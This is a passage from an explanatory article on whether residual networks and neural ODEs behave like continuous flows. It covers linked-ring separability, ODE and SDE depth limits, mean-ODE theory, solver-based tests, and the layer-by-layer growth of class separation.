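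The motion in step 3 is the one Olah used to animate tanh layers. It works in any number of dimensions and for any monotonic activation, meaning one that never switches between rising and falling. In d dimensions, two closed shapes can link if their dimensions add up to d − 1. In the plane, a point and a circle around it count as linked, so the theorem also covers the disc and the ring.

### Unlinking by folding

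A non-monotonic activation breaks step 3, because points can pass through each other when the order of their coordinates reverses. With the absolute value, four folds are enough to separate the rings. Fold y to |y|, replace y by 1 − y, and then fold all three coordinates. The rings become

X = (|cos t|, 1 − |sin t|, 0) and Y = (0, |cos s|, |sin s|).

Now y + z − x equals 1 − |sin t| − |cos t| on X, which is at most 0, and |cos s| + |sin s| on Y, which is at least 1. The plane y + z − x = 1/2 therefore separates X and Y.

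A residual network can make these folds with ReLU alone, because |x| = x + 2 ReLU(−x). Two residual blocks are enough here, one to fold y and the other to fold x and z and to fold y again at y = 1. Ren and Lim stress that the folds depend on "discrete, non-infinitesimal residuals". A neural ODE cannot change the linking number, however long it runs.

They rank the main types of network by what they can do when no layer is wider than the input.

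| Type of network | Merge separate pieces | Fill holes | Unlink two rings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flows and other homeomorphisms | No | No | No |
| Plain, monotonic activation (ReLU, tanh) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plain, non-monotonic activation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Residual | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transformer without skip connections | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Transformers are the networks behind most language models. Their attention layers replace each item with an average of several items, using weights that depend on the input. Ren and Lim construct one that produces a smooth V-shaped curve, which can serve as a fold.

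The ranking depends on the limit on width. One extra neuron per layer lets a plain ReLU network give any two separate classes different scores, so a linear last layer can distinguish them.

### What narrow networks learned

A theorem about what a network can represent doesn't establish what it will learn in training. Ren and Lim thickened the two rings into tubes, sampled 3,000 points from each, and trained networks with three neurons per layer from 30 random starts at each depth. The table gives the percentage accuracy on held-out points.

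| Depth | Plain ReLU, mean | Plain ReLU, best | Residual, mean | Residual, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83.9 | 92.0 | 97.5 | 100 |
| 4 | 76.5 | 92.3 | 97.3 | 100 |
| 5 | 74.3 | 91.2 | 98.5 | 100 |
| 6 | 69.9 | 91.9 | 96.6 | 100 |
| 7 | 64.8 | 91.5 | 97.5 | 100 |
| 8 | 66.2 | 91.5 | 97.5 | 100 |

In a second experiment, with depths up to 20, the best plain ReLU network reached 92.8%. Networks with GELU, an activation that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs and then returns towards zero, reached 100% at some depths.

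The best runs are the fairest test of the theorem, because the averages also reflect how often training failed. Plain ReLU networks with 20 layers did little better than guessing. The theorem rules out perfect separation, but it does not imply a limit of 92.8%, since how close a network gets depends on the training.

Ren and Lim also followed the rings through individual networks. In a plain ReLU network, the smallest distance between the classes fell from 0.83 to 0.06 after the first layer and to zero after the second, so the rings had collided. In a residual network, the linking number changed from −1 to 0 in the first layer while the rings stayed 0.38 apart. No homeomorphism of the space could have done this, so that layer must have folded it. The later layers increased the distance to 3.73, which a flow could also have done.

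The same kind of fold appeared in the plane, where a residual network with two neurons per layer learned to separate a disc from a ring. Its first block added approximately 2 ReLU(−x), and several random starts led to similar folds. Gradient descent can therefore arrive at the folding identity without anyone building it in.

Residual networks lost their advantage on a harder version of the task. Ren and Lim placed several pairs of linked spheres in five-dimensional space and trained networks with five neurons per layer. The table gives the best percentage accuracy over 100 random starts.

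| Linked pairs | Plain ReLU | Residual ReLU | Plain GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.6 | 100 | 98.8 |
| 10 | 87.9 | 85.4 | 91.1 |
| 50 | 80.2 | 80.9 | 84.8 |

With ten pairs, the residual networks did worse than the plain ReLU networks, even though only residual networks can in principle unlink the spheres.

Extra width helped more reliably, but one extra neuron was not enough. For ten linked pairs in seven dimensions, plain ReLU networks averaged 87.9% with seven neurons per layer and 86.7% with eight, the width at which the theorem stops applying. They needed 28 neurons per layer to average 99.4%.

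### Looking for links in photographs

Ren and Lim looked for linking in CIFAR10 to find out whether it matters for real images. They reduced each image from 3,072 numbers to three, keeping the directions in which the images vary most. They then connected neighbouring images of the same class and searched for loops in one class that linked with loops in another. They repeated the search 11 times with randomly altered copies of the images. Of the 45 pairs of classes, 27 were linked in more than 70% of the runs. Deer and dogs were linked in 91% of the runs, and frogs and ships in 18%.

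Ren and Lim then trained image networks whose layers held at most 3,072 numbers. On deer and dogs, the best non-monotonic activation reached 90.8% accuracy and the best monotonic one 89.6%, a gap of 1.2 percentage points. On frogs and ships, the gap was 0.1 points. When they added skip connections, the gap on deer and dogs disappeared, as their theory predicts.

In a similar comparison on birds and deer, the gap was largest, at 6.5 percentage points, for the images nearest to a detected link. But there were only 31 such images, so the gap amounts to about two images.

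Ren and Lim call the evidence suggestive and correlational, and warn that the projection to three dimensions may have created some of the links. When they projected the images in random directions instead, between 31 and 43 of the 45 pairs appeared linked, which gives reason for concern. Some pairs also look more alike than others, as deer and dogs do compared with frogs and ships, and this similarity could make a pair both harder to classify and more likely to appear linked.

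The number of dimensions is a deeper problem. Two loops can link only in three-dimensional space. Two image classes could link in the original 3,072 dimensions only if they contained closed shapes whose dimensions add up to 3,071. If each class were a 100-dimensional surface, no two classes could link.

### A skip connection does not make a flow

A network with skip connections is not necessarily close to a flow, even though the flow view began with the resemblance between a residual block and an Euler step. Neither a flow nor a ReLU network of width three without skip connections can unlink the linked rings. Adding skip connections lets the network unlink them, so in this case they make it less like a flow.

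If the added change f(x) varies slowly enough from point to point, the block meets the invertibility condition described earlier and cannot fold anything. But f(x) = 2 ReLU(−x) varies too quickly to meet that condition, and the block folds the space in half. Both blocks have the same skip connection, so a diagram of the architecture does not show whether a block folds.

Jacobsen and colleagues showed with an invertible ImageNet network that folding isn't inevitable either. Wide layers leave room to move classes around each other, so the theorem about linked rings doesn't apply to them.

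## Whether trained residual networks behave like flows

A residual block can follow a flow or fold the space, depending on the weights it learns in training. Several groups have studied what trained residual networks approach as their depth grows. The limit is sometimes an ordinary differential equation (ODE), which generates a flow, and sometimes a differential equation with a noise term. In other cases there is no such limit.

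### What an ODE limit requires

Let L now stand for the number of residual blocks, and write the network as

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + (1/L) f(xₖ, θₖ),

where θₖ stands for the weights of block k. Depth then runs from time 0 to time 1 in steps of 1/L. The network approaches the flow of an ODE if two conditions hold:

- each block's change shrinks like 1/L, so that a point covers a finite distance in ever shorter steps;
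- the combined effect of neighbouring blocks varies smoothly with depth, so that a point has a definite velocity to follow.

If each block's change shrinks as L grows, that alone can rule out folds. When f has a Lipschitz constant of at most K at every depth, each block's change has a Lipschitz constant of at most K/L, so no block can map two different points to the same point once L exceeds K.

Smoothness is the harder condition. Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, bound the distance between a residual network and an ODE that passes through all its blocks by

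C(e^K − 1) / (2KL),

where C is the greatest acceleration that the ODE gives to any point. If neighbouring blocks have unrelated weights, the velocity changes by a fixed amount within a time of 1/L, so C grows like L. The bound then stays the same size however deep the network is.

Sander and colleagues give an example in which the weight θ alternates between 1 and −1 from block to block, and f is θ². Each of the L blocks adds 1/L, so the network moves each point by 1. They build an ODE by interpolating the weights, which pass through 0 between each block and the next. The average of θ² is then 1/3, so the ODE moves each point by only 1/3, whatever the network's depth. The mismatch comes from the choice of ODE. Interpolating the blocks' changes instead of their weights gives a constant velocity of 1, and that flow matches the network exactly.

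When the weights are random, the size of each block's change is critical. If each block moves a point left or right by s with equal probability, the typical displacement after L blocks is s√L.

| Size of each push | 100 blocks | 10,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1/L | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1/√L | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |

Marion, Fermanian and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime*, prove a similar result for untrained networks with the usual independent random weights. If each block's change is multiplied by 1/√L, the network approaches a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which adds fresh noise to the motion at every moment. A much smaller factor, such as 1/L, leaves the input almost unchanged, while a much larger one makes the representation grow exponentially. They had to correlate the initial weights of neighbouring blocks to get an ODE that moves points before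 training.

### Trained weights at great depth

In *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks*, Cohen, Cont and colleagues (2021) examined the weights of trained, fully connected residual networks. The networks had up to 10,321 blocks for a simulated task in 10 dimensions, and up to 942 blocks for MNIST images, each reduced to 25 numbers. They made the factor in front of each block trainable instead of fixing it at 1/L, and added no penalty to make neighbouring blocks similar.

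They distinguish two regimes. In one, the weights approach a continuous function of depth when multiplied by a suitable power of L. In the other, the weights also contain noise that resembles the steps of a random walk. The running total of these steps approaches a continuous, jagged curve, although the steps themselves never become a smooth function of depth.

| Network | How sizes change with depth | Weights from block to block | Limit |
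|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, tanh | Factor like L^(−0.7), weights like L^(−0.2) or L^(−0.3) | Smooth | Linear ODE |
| Fully connected, ReLU | Trend like L^(−0.8) or L^(−0.9), noise like L^(−0.5) | Irregular | Probably an SDE |
| Convolutional, ReLU | Largest weights hardly shrink | Large in only a few blocks | Neither |

The tanh networks look like good news for the flow view, since their weights became smooth without any encouragement. But the limiting ODE is

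dx/dt = A(t)x + b(t),

with no activation function. The numbers that enter tanh shrink as the network gets deeper, and tanh(z) is almost equal to z when z is small. Such an ODE moves all points by a single invertible matrix and a shift, which turn flat boundaries into flat boundaries. It cannot make any classes linearly separable that were not so already. Any separating that these networks do must therefore come from their distance to the limit, which closes slowly: L^(−0.2) is still 0.16 at 10,321 blocks.

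In the ReLU networks, the noise shrinks only like 1/√L, too slowly to average out. When Cohen and colleagues removed it and kept the smooth trend, the training loss rose about tenfold. Their proof of the SDE limit covers smooth activations, so the limit remains a conjecture for ReLU. A network described by an SDE could still avoid folding the space, because the same noise acts on every input, and a theorem by Hiroshi Kunita guarantees that different points stay apart if the equation's coefficients are well behaved. However, the SDE has no smooth velocity field.

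*Asymptotic Analysis of Deep Residual Networks* (Cont, Rossier and Xu, 2023) extends the analysis to the gradients backpropagated during training. In the noisy regime, the gradient at one depth depends on the representations at all depths, so the backward pass does not follow the simple backward equation that earlier work on neural SDEs proposed.

The convolutional networks are the closest to those used in practice. Cohen and colleagues trained them on CIFAR10 with 8 to 121 residual connections. The largest weights were nearly the same size at every depth, and neither condition for an ODE limit held.

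### When a more accurate solver changes the answer

Even a neural ODE can stop behaving like an ODE, because the computer follows its vector field in a finite number of steps and training adjusts the field to suit those steps. For example, a classifier could use the field f(x) = −2x again and decide the class by the sign of the final position. One Euler step of size 1 sends 1 to −1, but four steps of size 1/4 send it to 1/16, so a more accurate solver reverses the prediction.

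Ott, Hennig and colleagues (2020), in *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?*, turned this into a test by training neural ODEs with a fixed step size, then evaluating them with shorter steps or a more accurate method. One task was to predict which of three valleys a moving particle would come to rest in. When a model was trained with steps of 1/256, its trajectories did not cross and its accuracy stayed the same under finer solvers, but a model trained with steps of 1/8 had crossing trajectories and its accuracy dropped sharply.

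They found a critical step size on each of their four data sets, which included MNIST and CIFAR10. Below it, the choice of solver did not matter. When they tested each model with the solver used in training, accuracy showed no clear dependence on the step size, so one cannot tell from a good score which kind of model one has. They also built the test into training. Every 50 updates, the algorithm checks the model's accuracy with a more accurate solver and shortens the step if the accuracy falls.

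Ordinary residual networks have no solver to swap, but Sander and colleagues tried something similar. They used the adjoint method, which for a residual network means recovering each representation from the one after it:

xₖ ≈ xₖ₊₁ − (1/L) f(xₖ₊₁).

Reversing the blocks by this formula gives a total error of order 1/L if f is bounded and its Lipschitz constant does not grow with depth. The method failed when used to train ResNet-101, a standard 101-layer image network, on ImageNet. So the blocks of a network in common use do not take steps small enough to reverse by the formula. The method worked on much deeper networks, and for fine-tuning networks whose blocks initially shared the same weights.

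Great depth doesn't guarantee that a trained network behaves like a flow either. Sander and colleagues trained two networks of 300 layers. One learned the function x²/2, and its trajectories were smooth and did not cross. The other learned −x²/2, which reverses the order of positive numbers, and its trajectories were jagged and crossed. When each block's f is scaled by 1/300, reversing two points on a line requires some block whose f has a Lipschitz constant of at least 300, and training can produce such a block if the task requires it.

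### Smooth initial weights

If neighbouring blocks start with similar weights, they receive similar inputs and similar gradients, so training should keep them similar. Sander and colleagues proved this for blocks without an activation function, provided the initial loss is small. The differences between neighbours stay of order 1/L however long training continues. But linear blocks cannot help separate classes, so the result needed extending to blocks with an activation function.

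Marion, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Regularization of Deep Residual Networks Towards Neural ODEs*, proved a version for smooth nonlinear activations. They gave every block the same random input weights and set its output weights to zero, so the network began as the identity. For any fixed training time, the weights of neighbouring blocks differ by less than a constant divided by L, and the network approaches a neural ODE as L grows. The constant may increase exponentially with training time. If the blocks are wide enough relative to the number of training examples, and the target values are small enough, the network still approaches a neural ODE when training continues until the loss reaches zero.

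They then trained convolutional networks with the factor 1/L on CIFAR10 and judged by eye whether the trained weights varied smoothly with depth. The table gives the median test accuracy over five runs.

| Activation | Same initial weights in every block | Independent initial weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8%, smooth | 59.6%, irregular |
| GELU | 79.9%, smooth | 85.7%, irregular |
| ReLU | 88.1%, irregular | 88.4%, irregular |

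The weights varied smoothly from layer to layer only in networks that had a special initialization and did not use ReLU. The networks with irregular weights were the most accurate. Marion and colleagues concluded that networks with irregular weights do not approximate an ODE. If so, almost no network in practical use does, because nearly all start from independent random weights.

### Why irregular layers can still produce a smooth flow

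Chizat (2026), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, showed that the weights themselves need not be smooth. Suppose each block contains M units, such as neurons, and computes

xₖ = xₖ₋₁ + (1/(LM)) Σⱼ φ(xₖ₋₁, zⱼₖ),

where zⱼₖ holds the weights of unit j in block k, and φ is the push that one unit gives. All the initial weights are independent draws from one distribution, as in ordinary practice. As L grows, the network and its training approach gradient descent on

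dx/ds = E[φ(x, Z(s))].

Here s is depth, from 0 to 1, and E is the average over the random weights Z(s) at that depth. Chizat calls this a mean ODE.

The reason is averaging. In a network of 1,000 blocks, any ten consecutive blocks cover 1% of the depth. A point hardly moves while it passes through them, so all 10M units push it from nearly the same place. The individual pushes may differ widely, but their total is close to 10M times the average push. With more blocks, the same 1% of the depth contains more units, so the total becomes more predictable.

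Chizat proves that training, which could spoil this by making the units depend on each other, does so only slightly. A unit's update depends on its own weights, the representation that reaches it and the gradient that comes back. In a deep network, the last two are nearly the same as in the mean ODE, whatever the other units' random initial weights. The units therefore stay almost independent, which probability theorists call propagation of chaos.

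The velocity in a mean ODE is the average of the pushes, which differs from the push of a unit with average weights. In the example with θ² and weights of 1 and −1, the average push is 1, but a unit with the average weight, 0, gives no push. Irregular weights therefore don't show that a network fails to follow an ODE, contrary to what Marion and colleagues inferred in 2023. For the same reason, smoothing the weights, as Cohen and colleagues did, could ruin a network that follows a flow closely. The ReLU networks of Cohen and colleagues still don't have an ODE limit, but this is because their noise shrinks too slowly.

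Averaging may also help explain why independent initial weights gave higher accuracy with GELU. A network whose blocks all start with the same M units has only M different units at initialization, compared with LM when the weights are independent.

The mean ODE also fits the 2022 finding that, with a factor of 1/L, an untrained network barely moves its input. When the initial pushes average to zero, the mean ODE doesn't move the input at all before training. In the network itself, random pushes of size 1/L from L blocks add up to only about 1/√L. Gradient descent then gives the units a common tendency, and pushes of the same size in a common direction add up to about 1.

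### The error at two depths

After a fixed number of gradient steps, the difference between the network and the mean ODE is, with high probability, at most a constant times

1/L + 1/√(LM).

The first term is the error of Euler's method. The second comes from replacing an average over all possible units with a sample of LM of them. An earlier bound by Ding and colleagues had 1/√M in place of the second term, which does not shrink when only the depth grows.

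Chizat measured the error in an experiment with tanh blocks and ten training examples in ten dimensions. After 100 gradient steps, when the loss was close to zero, the error in the output closely followed 0.15/L + 0.22/√(LM). The table evaluates this formula at two depths.

| Blocks (L) | Units per block (M) | Step error | Sampling error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 0.0060 | 0.0440 | 0.050 |
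| 400 | 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0110 | 0.011 |
| 25 | 100 | 0.0060 | 0.0044 | 0.010 |
| 400 | 100 | 0.0004 | 0.0011 | 0.0015 |

Making the network 16 times as deep divides the step error by 16 and the sampling error by 4. Greater depth brings the network close to the flow even with a single unit per block.

The theorem holds for a fixed number of training steps as the depth grows. Its constant depends on that number, so the theorem does not determine how deep a network must be to stay near its ODE through a long training run. It also assumes that φ is smooth, which excludes ReLU.

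The result also depends on the size of the pushes. Suppose we multiply them all by a factor α. If α grows more slowly than √(LM), the network still approaches an ODE, but in a lazy regime, where the weights hardly move during training and each block responds almost linearly to their changes. If α grows as fast as √(LM), the initial noise no longer averages out and the limit is again an SDE.

### Larger networks and longer representations

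The constant in that theorem also depends on D, the number of coordinates in the representation. Chizat showed that when each block is a two-layer network, the sampling term becomes √(D/(LM)). Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*, then let D grow together with L and M, which adds an error of 1/√D. They require M to be at least proportional to D, and note that in Meta's Llama 3 language models M is three to four times as large as D. With 32 blocks at that ratio, √(D/(LM)) is about 0.1.

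The constant in front of these terms grows faster than exponentially with the number of training steps and training examples, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a network of practical size after a practical amount of training.

*Infinite ResNets are Gaussian Mean ODEs* (Chaintron, Chizat and Maass, November 2026) removes some of these restrictions. Its bounds do not depend on the number of training examples and require only that LM be much larger than D, but the number of training steps must still stay bounded. Given a single prompt, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found the complete argument for dropping the stricter condition on M. The paper also sketches, without a proof, a similar limit for mixture-of-experts models, which send each input through only some of their units.

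The same paper shows that as D goes to infinity, the flow for an input of p numbers and an output of m numbers becomes a mean ODE with only p + m coordinates. The input fills the first p coordinates, the other m start at zero, and the network reads its output from those m. Zhang and colleagues used the same arrangement to prove that augmented flows can match any network. For the disc and the ring with a single output score, the limit is a flow in three dimensions, which can lift the disc out of the plane. The extra coordinate comes from ordinary training of a very wide and deep network, so nobody has to add it by hand.

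### The missing factor

Most residual networks in use do not contain the factor 1/L. A standard transformer adds the output of each attention or feedforward layer to that layer's input without scaling it down, however deep the network is. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested transformers with factors proportional to 1/√L and 1/L in *Don't be lazy*, adjusting the learning rates and other training settings to match. They call the 1/L version CompleteP.

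Dey and colleagues wanted to avoid retuning a model whenever its depth changes. In their main comparison, the best learning rate and initial weight scale stayed the same from 2 to 128 layers only under CompleteP. At 1.9 billion parameters, CompleteP also used less training computation than μP, a widely used recipe that adjusts a model's settings for its width but not its depth. It saved 11.8% for models of the best shape and 34.4% for models with 179 layers. So the scaling that an ODE limit requires can make language models more efficient to train. They did not test whether the trained models follow a flow.

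A network whose formula lacks the 1/L factor may still acquire it in training. Cohen and colleagues' tanh networks learned a factor that shrank like L^(−0.7), and their weights also shrank, which made up the rest of the 1/L. Marion and colleagues' 2022 paper mentions experiments in which transformers learned a separate factor for each layer, and these factors ended up near 1/L. So the formula alone doesn't show whether a trained network without the factor behaves like a flow.

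### Similar directions in neighbouring layers

Most of this evidence comes from networks built or scaled to study the limit. Jeong, Paeng and Suh (2026), in *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks*, offer a measurement that works on any trained network whose layers have the same shape. A weight matrix stretches its input most strongly along one direction, called its leading right singular vector. They average the absolute cosine of the angle between these directions over all pairs of neighbouring layers. A score of 1 means the directions coincide, ignoring sign. For random directions in 256 dimensions, the score is about 0.05.

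They trained networks with 16 layers of 256 neurons on MNIST, three times for each design.

| Network | Score | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Residual connections and ReLU | 0.96 | 97.6% |
| Residual connections, no activation | 0.26 | 90.9% |
| ReLU, no residual connections | 0.36 | 72.7% |

Residual connections pass nearly the same error signal to neighbouring layers, so the leading directions of the gradients had a score of 0.95 before the first update, when the score of the weights was 0.04. The activation matters because it ties all layers to the same coordinate axes. Without it, one can rotate the coordinates of one layer relative to the next and adjust the matrices so that the network computes the same function. Such rotations don't change the loss, and the optimiser drifts along them. In a run that started from very small weights, the score of the network without an activation reached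 0.99 after one pass through the data and fell to about 0.19 by the fifteenth. When Jeong and colleagues removed the drift from each update, the score remained between 0.83 and 0.93 over the same period.

A high score shows that neighbouring layers respond most strongly to similar features of their input, as one would expect if they were snapshots of one slowly changing field. But the score compares only one direction per layer. When Jeong and colleagues averaged over all directions, weighted by strength, the score of the best network above fell from 0.96 to 0.25. The score also ignores the size of each layer's change, which determines whether the layer can fold the space, so sixteen identical copies of a block that folds the space would score a perfect 1. Conversely, a network of the kind Chizat studied could score low, because its irregular weights produce a smooth flow only on average.

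The pattern extends to some parts of transformers, but not all. In the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B, Jeong and colleagues compared input directions for the matrices that read from the representation and output directions for those that write to it. Random directions would score about 0.01.

| Matrix | Part of the layer | Reads or writes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Attention | Reads | 0.82 |
| Key | Attention | Reads | 0.77 |
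| Value | Attention | Reads | 0.13 |
| Output | Attention | Writes | 0.89 |
| Gate | Feedforward | Reads | 0.80 |
| Up | Feedforward | Reads | 0.61 |
| Down | Feedforward | Writes | 0.70 |

Only the value matrix has no nonlinear function acting directly on its coordinates. When Jeong and colleagues added such a function in a small transformer, the score for the value matrix's output directions rose from 0.04 to 0.47, and the model predicted text about as well as before. When they instead removed the activation next to the gate matrix, that matrix's score fell from 0.66 to 0.37, while perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 3%. A language model can evidently lose much of this similarity and still predict text almost as well.

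### Which networks qualify, and how to test one

Neural ODEs behave like flows if the solver steps used in training are small enough, and Ott and colleagues' test can confirm this for a particular model. Among residual networks, the best candidates are deep ones with a factor of 1/L on each residual branch, a smooth activation and ordinary random initial weights. CompleteP transformers come closest to this description, although the theorems support even these only for a limited amount of training. Nothing in the design of standard image ResNets or transformers makes them follow a flow. The evidence is against ResNet-101 behaving like one, and the original ResNet design can merge points because it applies ReLU after each addition.

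Anyone with the weights can adapt the solver test to a network whose blocks have the form x + f(x). Replace each block with two half-steps that use the same weights,

y = x + f(x)/2, followed by y + f(y)/2,

and compare the final representations and predictions with the original ones. If the network is close to a flow, almost nothing changes, and halving the steps again changes even less. The folding block with f(x) = 2 ReLU(−x) fails clearly: it sends −1 to 1, but two half-steps send −1 to 0.

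Haber and Ruthotto also doubled the number of blocks, but they interpolated the new weights. That would be too strict a test for a network with irregular weights, because averaging two unrelated units gives a different unit. Half-steps avoid this problem because they leave the weights unchanged.

A network that passes is close to a flow, but the velocity field of that flow may still jump from block to block. One can test whether only the combined effect of neighbouring blocks matters by applying two of them at the same point, as x + f(x) + g(x), instead of one after the other. If the result changes little as more blocks are grouped this way, each group has a well-defined average velocity, and one can check whether that velocity varies smoothly with depth.

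A network can fail the half-step test without folding the space. For example, the block x + 2x triples every number, while two half-steps multiply it by four, so the block fails even though it never merges two points. Proving a fold requires finding two different inputs that a block sends to the same place.

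## How separation builds up from layer to layer

If a network's layers move data in many small steps along a smooth field, one might expect the classes to draw apart a little at every layer. Several groups have checked this by measuring class separation after each layer of a trained network. Their results range from an even increase at every layer to a sudden change near the output, partly because they measure separation in different ways.

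### Three measures of separation

He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, compare the spread within classes to the spread between them. Let SS_w be the average squared distance of the points from their own class mean, and SS_b the average squared distance of the class means from the overall mean, with each class weighted by its size. In one dimension, the measure is D = SS_w / SS_b. In several dimensions both quantities are matrices, and

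D = trace(SS_w SS_b⁺),

where SS_b⁺ inverts SS_b only along the directions in which the class means differ. A small D means that the points lie close to their class means, compared with the distances between those means.

For example, let class A consist of the numbers −1 and 1, and class B of −3 and 5. No single cut separates them. A layer that computes |x| moves both points of A to 1, and the points of B to 3 and 5.

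| | Before the layer | After the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Class means (A, B) | 0, 1 | 1, 4 |
| Spread within classes, SS_w | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| Spread between classes, SS_b | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| D | 34 | 0.22 |

D is related to linear separability but doesn't measure the same thing. If A has points at 0 and 9 and B has points at 10 and 19, a cut at 9.5 separates them, yet D is 0.81. If instead A has 99 points at 0 and one at 11, and B has 100 points at 10, no cut separates them, even though D is only about 0.02.

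*How deep is deep enough* (Schilling, Metzner and colleagues, 2019) introduced the generalised discrimination value (GDV). It also compares the spread within classes to the distance between them, but first rescales every coordinate to the same mean and spread. The GDV is 0 if the labels are shuffled at random and −1 if the classes are perfectly separated. Two round clouds of points centred at (0, 0) and (1, 1) have a GDV of −0.72 if their standard deviation is 0.2 in each direction, and −0.14 if it is 1. A straight line can classify about 99.98% of the points correctly in the first case and 76% in the second, so a line can separate two classes almost perfectly even when their GDV is well above −1.

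Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) measure linear separability directly in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers*. They subtract every point of B from every point of A. The classes are linearly separable exactly when all these differences lie on one side of some flat boundary through the origin, so the score is the largest share of differences that any such boundary can put on one side. In the example above, the differences before the layer are 2, −6, 4 and −4, which gives a score of 0.5. After the layer, all the differences are negative, which gives a score of 1. Computing the score exactly is too slow for large data sets, so they use approximations. A more common method is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the output of one layer while the network's weights stay fixed.

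### Even motion can separate classes suddenly

A flow does not have to improve any of these measures gradually. Under the field that lifted the disc out of the plane, a point's height at time t is t(1/4 − r²), so the plane z = 0 separates the disc from the ring at every t > 0.

D behaves the same way. At the start the two class means coincide, so D has no finite value. If each class has the same number of points, spread evenly over its area, D is about 0.12 immediately afterwards and never changes, because the heights within each class spread out exactly as fast as the class means move apart. The GDV rescales the heights, so it also jumps at once and then stays constant, while the raw distance between the classes grows steadily.

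Gradual separation is therefore a separate claim about which flows training finds, and a sudden jump in separability would not by itself refute the flow view.

### A constant factor per layer

The best-known evidence for regular progress comes from He and Su. They mostly trained plain ReLU networks with 100 neurons per layer on 1,000 images from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing in ten classes, which they shrank to 10 × 10 pixels. By the end of training, D fell by a roughly constant factor ρ at each layer:

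D after l layers ≈ ρ^l × D of the input.

In a 20-layer network, ρ was 0.818, so D halved about every three and a half layers. The 19 layers before the final classifier reduced D to about 2% of its initial value.

He and Su call this the law of equi-separation. It appears only after long training. In an untrained network, D may rise with depth, and early in training the first layers improve faster than the later ones. In the 20-layer network, the pattern emerged after about 100 of the 600 passes through the data. They also found it with CIFAR10 images, with unequal class sizes, and in AlexNet and VGG, two older image networks without skip connections. In small residual networks, it held from block to block but not from layer to layer.

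The law has many exceptions. It was less clear in an 18-layer ResNet than in shallower ones, and only approximate on test images. It did not appear in BERT, a language model that He and Su fine-tuned to tell positive from negative film reviews. It also depended on batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's outputs to a standard mean and spread across a batch of examples. For most experiments, He and Su trained with five or seven different learning rates and reported the run that fitted the law best, so their results show that networks can follow the law, but not how often they do.

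They judged the fit by the correlation between log D and the layer number l, which was between −0.997 and −1 in their main experiments. A correlation near −1 is weaker evidence that D falls by a constant factor per layer than it may seem. If D fell in proportion to 1/l², the factor would rise from 0.25 to 0.90 over 20 layers, but the correlation would still be −0.93. One of their counterexamples had a correlation of −0.971. They trained the first ten layers of that network with the last ten frozen, then the last ten with the first ten frozen. It fitted the training data as well as a normally trained network but classified 19.67% of CIFAR10 test images correctly, compared with 23.85% for the normal network. Both figures are low because the networks were trained on only 1,000 tiny images.

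The law gives little support to the flow view in particular. D falls whether a layer merges points of the same class or only brings them closer together. The law is also clearest in plain networks, whose layers do not resemble Euler steps, and less clear in residual ones.

### The same curve at every depth

Schilling and colleagues found a less regular pattern in plain networks with 15 layers. On test images, the GDV went through up to three phases: no improvement, fast improvement, and then levelling off or slow improvement. The first phase was longer for more difficult data.

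| Data set | Layers in the initial phase | Layers in the fast phase | GDV after the fast phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 5 | about −0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2 | 5 | about −0.3 |
| CIFAR10 | 5 | 5 | about −0.1 |

In the initial phase, the separation between classes sometimes decreased before it increased. This is compatible with a flow, which may first have to move points of different classes past each other.

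Their comparison of networks of different depths is harder to reconcile with the idea that depth is time. They trained networks with 3, 7, 11 and 15 layers on CIFAR10, and the GDV followed the same curve from layer to layer in all of them. If a deeper network carried out the same flow in smaller steps, the seventh layer of the 15-layer network would be about halfway through the flow, while the seventh layer of the 7-layer network would be at the end. Instead, the two layers had about the same GDV, so the shallower networks seem to have carried out only the first part of the flow. This evidence comes from plain networks, which the flow view always fit less closely.

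### Straight and evenly spaced paths

In *Residual Alignment*, Li and Papyan (2024) provide the strongest evidence for orderly motion in residual networks. They trained networks with 16 residual blocks on MNIST, CIFAR10 and three other image datasets, and followed individual training images through the blocks. Each image's successive representations lay close to a straight line and were nearly equally spaced.

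To explain this, they computed each block's residual Jacobian, a matrix that describes how the change added by the block responds to a small movement of its input. Its top singular vectors are the directions in which this response is strongest, and its singular values give the strength. The Jacobians of different blocks were unrelated before training, but afterward their top singular vectors lined up, so the blocks stretched the data along the same few directions, numbering no more than the number of classes. In a fully connected network trained on CIFAR10, the top singular value of block i was close to 1/i for blocks after the fifth.

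The factor 1/i leads directly to equal spacing. Suppose there are two classes and every block stretches along a single direction. Block i multiplies a point's coordinate in that direction by 1 + 1/i. Starting from 1, the coordinate becomes

1 × 2 = 2, then 2 × 3/2 = 3, then 3 × 4/3 = 4,

and so on, while the other coordinates stay the same. These are also exact Euler steps of size 1 for dx/dt = x/t, whose trajectories are straight lines travelled at constant speed. In this idealised case, the network follows a flow perfectly.

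But the same calculation shows that the aligned blocks only widen the gap between classes that were already linearly separable when the alignment began. Together the blocks amount to one invertible matrix, as in the linear limit of Cohen and colleagues' tanh networks, and such a matrix cannot make inseparable classes separable. Li and Papyan compare a trained network to a set of conveyor belts, one for each class, and suggest that it misclassifies an image when the early layers put it on the wrong belt. On this account, the early layers do the harder part, sorting images by class, before the regular motion begins.

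When they removed the skip connections, the blocks no longer aligned. They used 8 blocks for this comparison because 16-block networks without skip connections failed to train. This alignment is therefore specific to residual networks, unlike He and Su's law.

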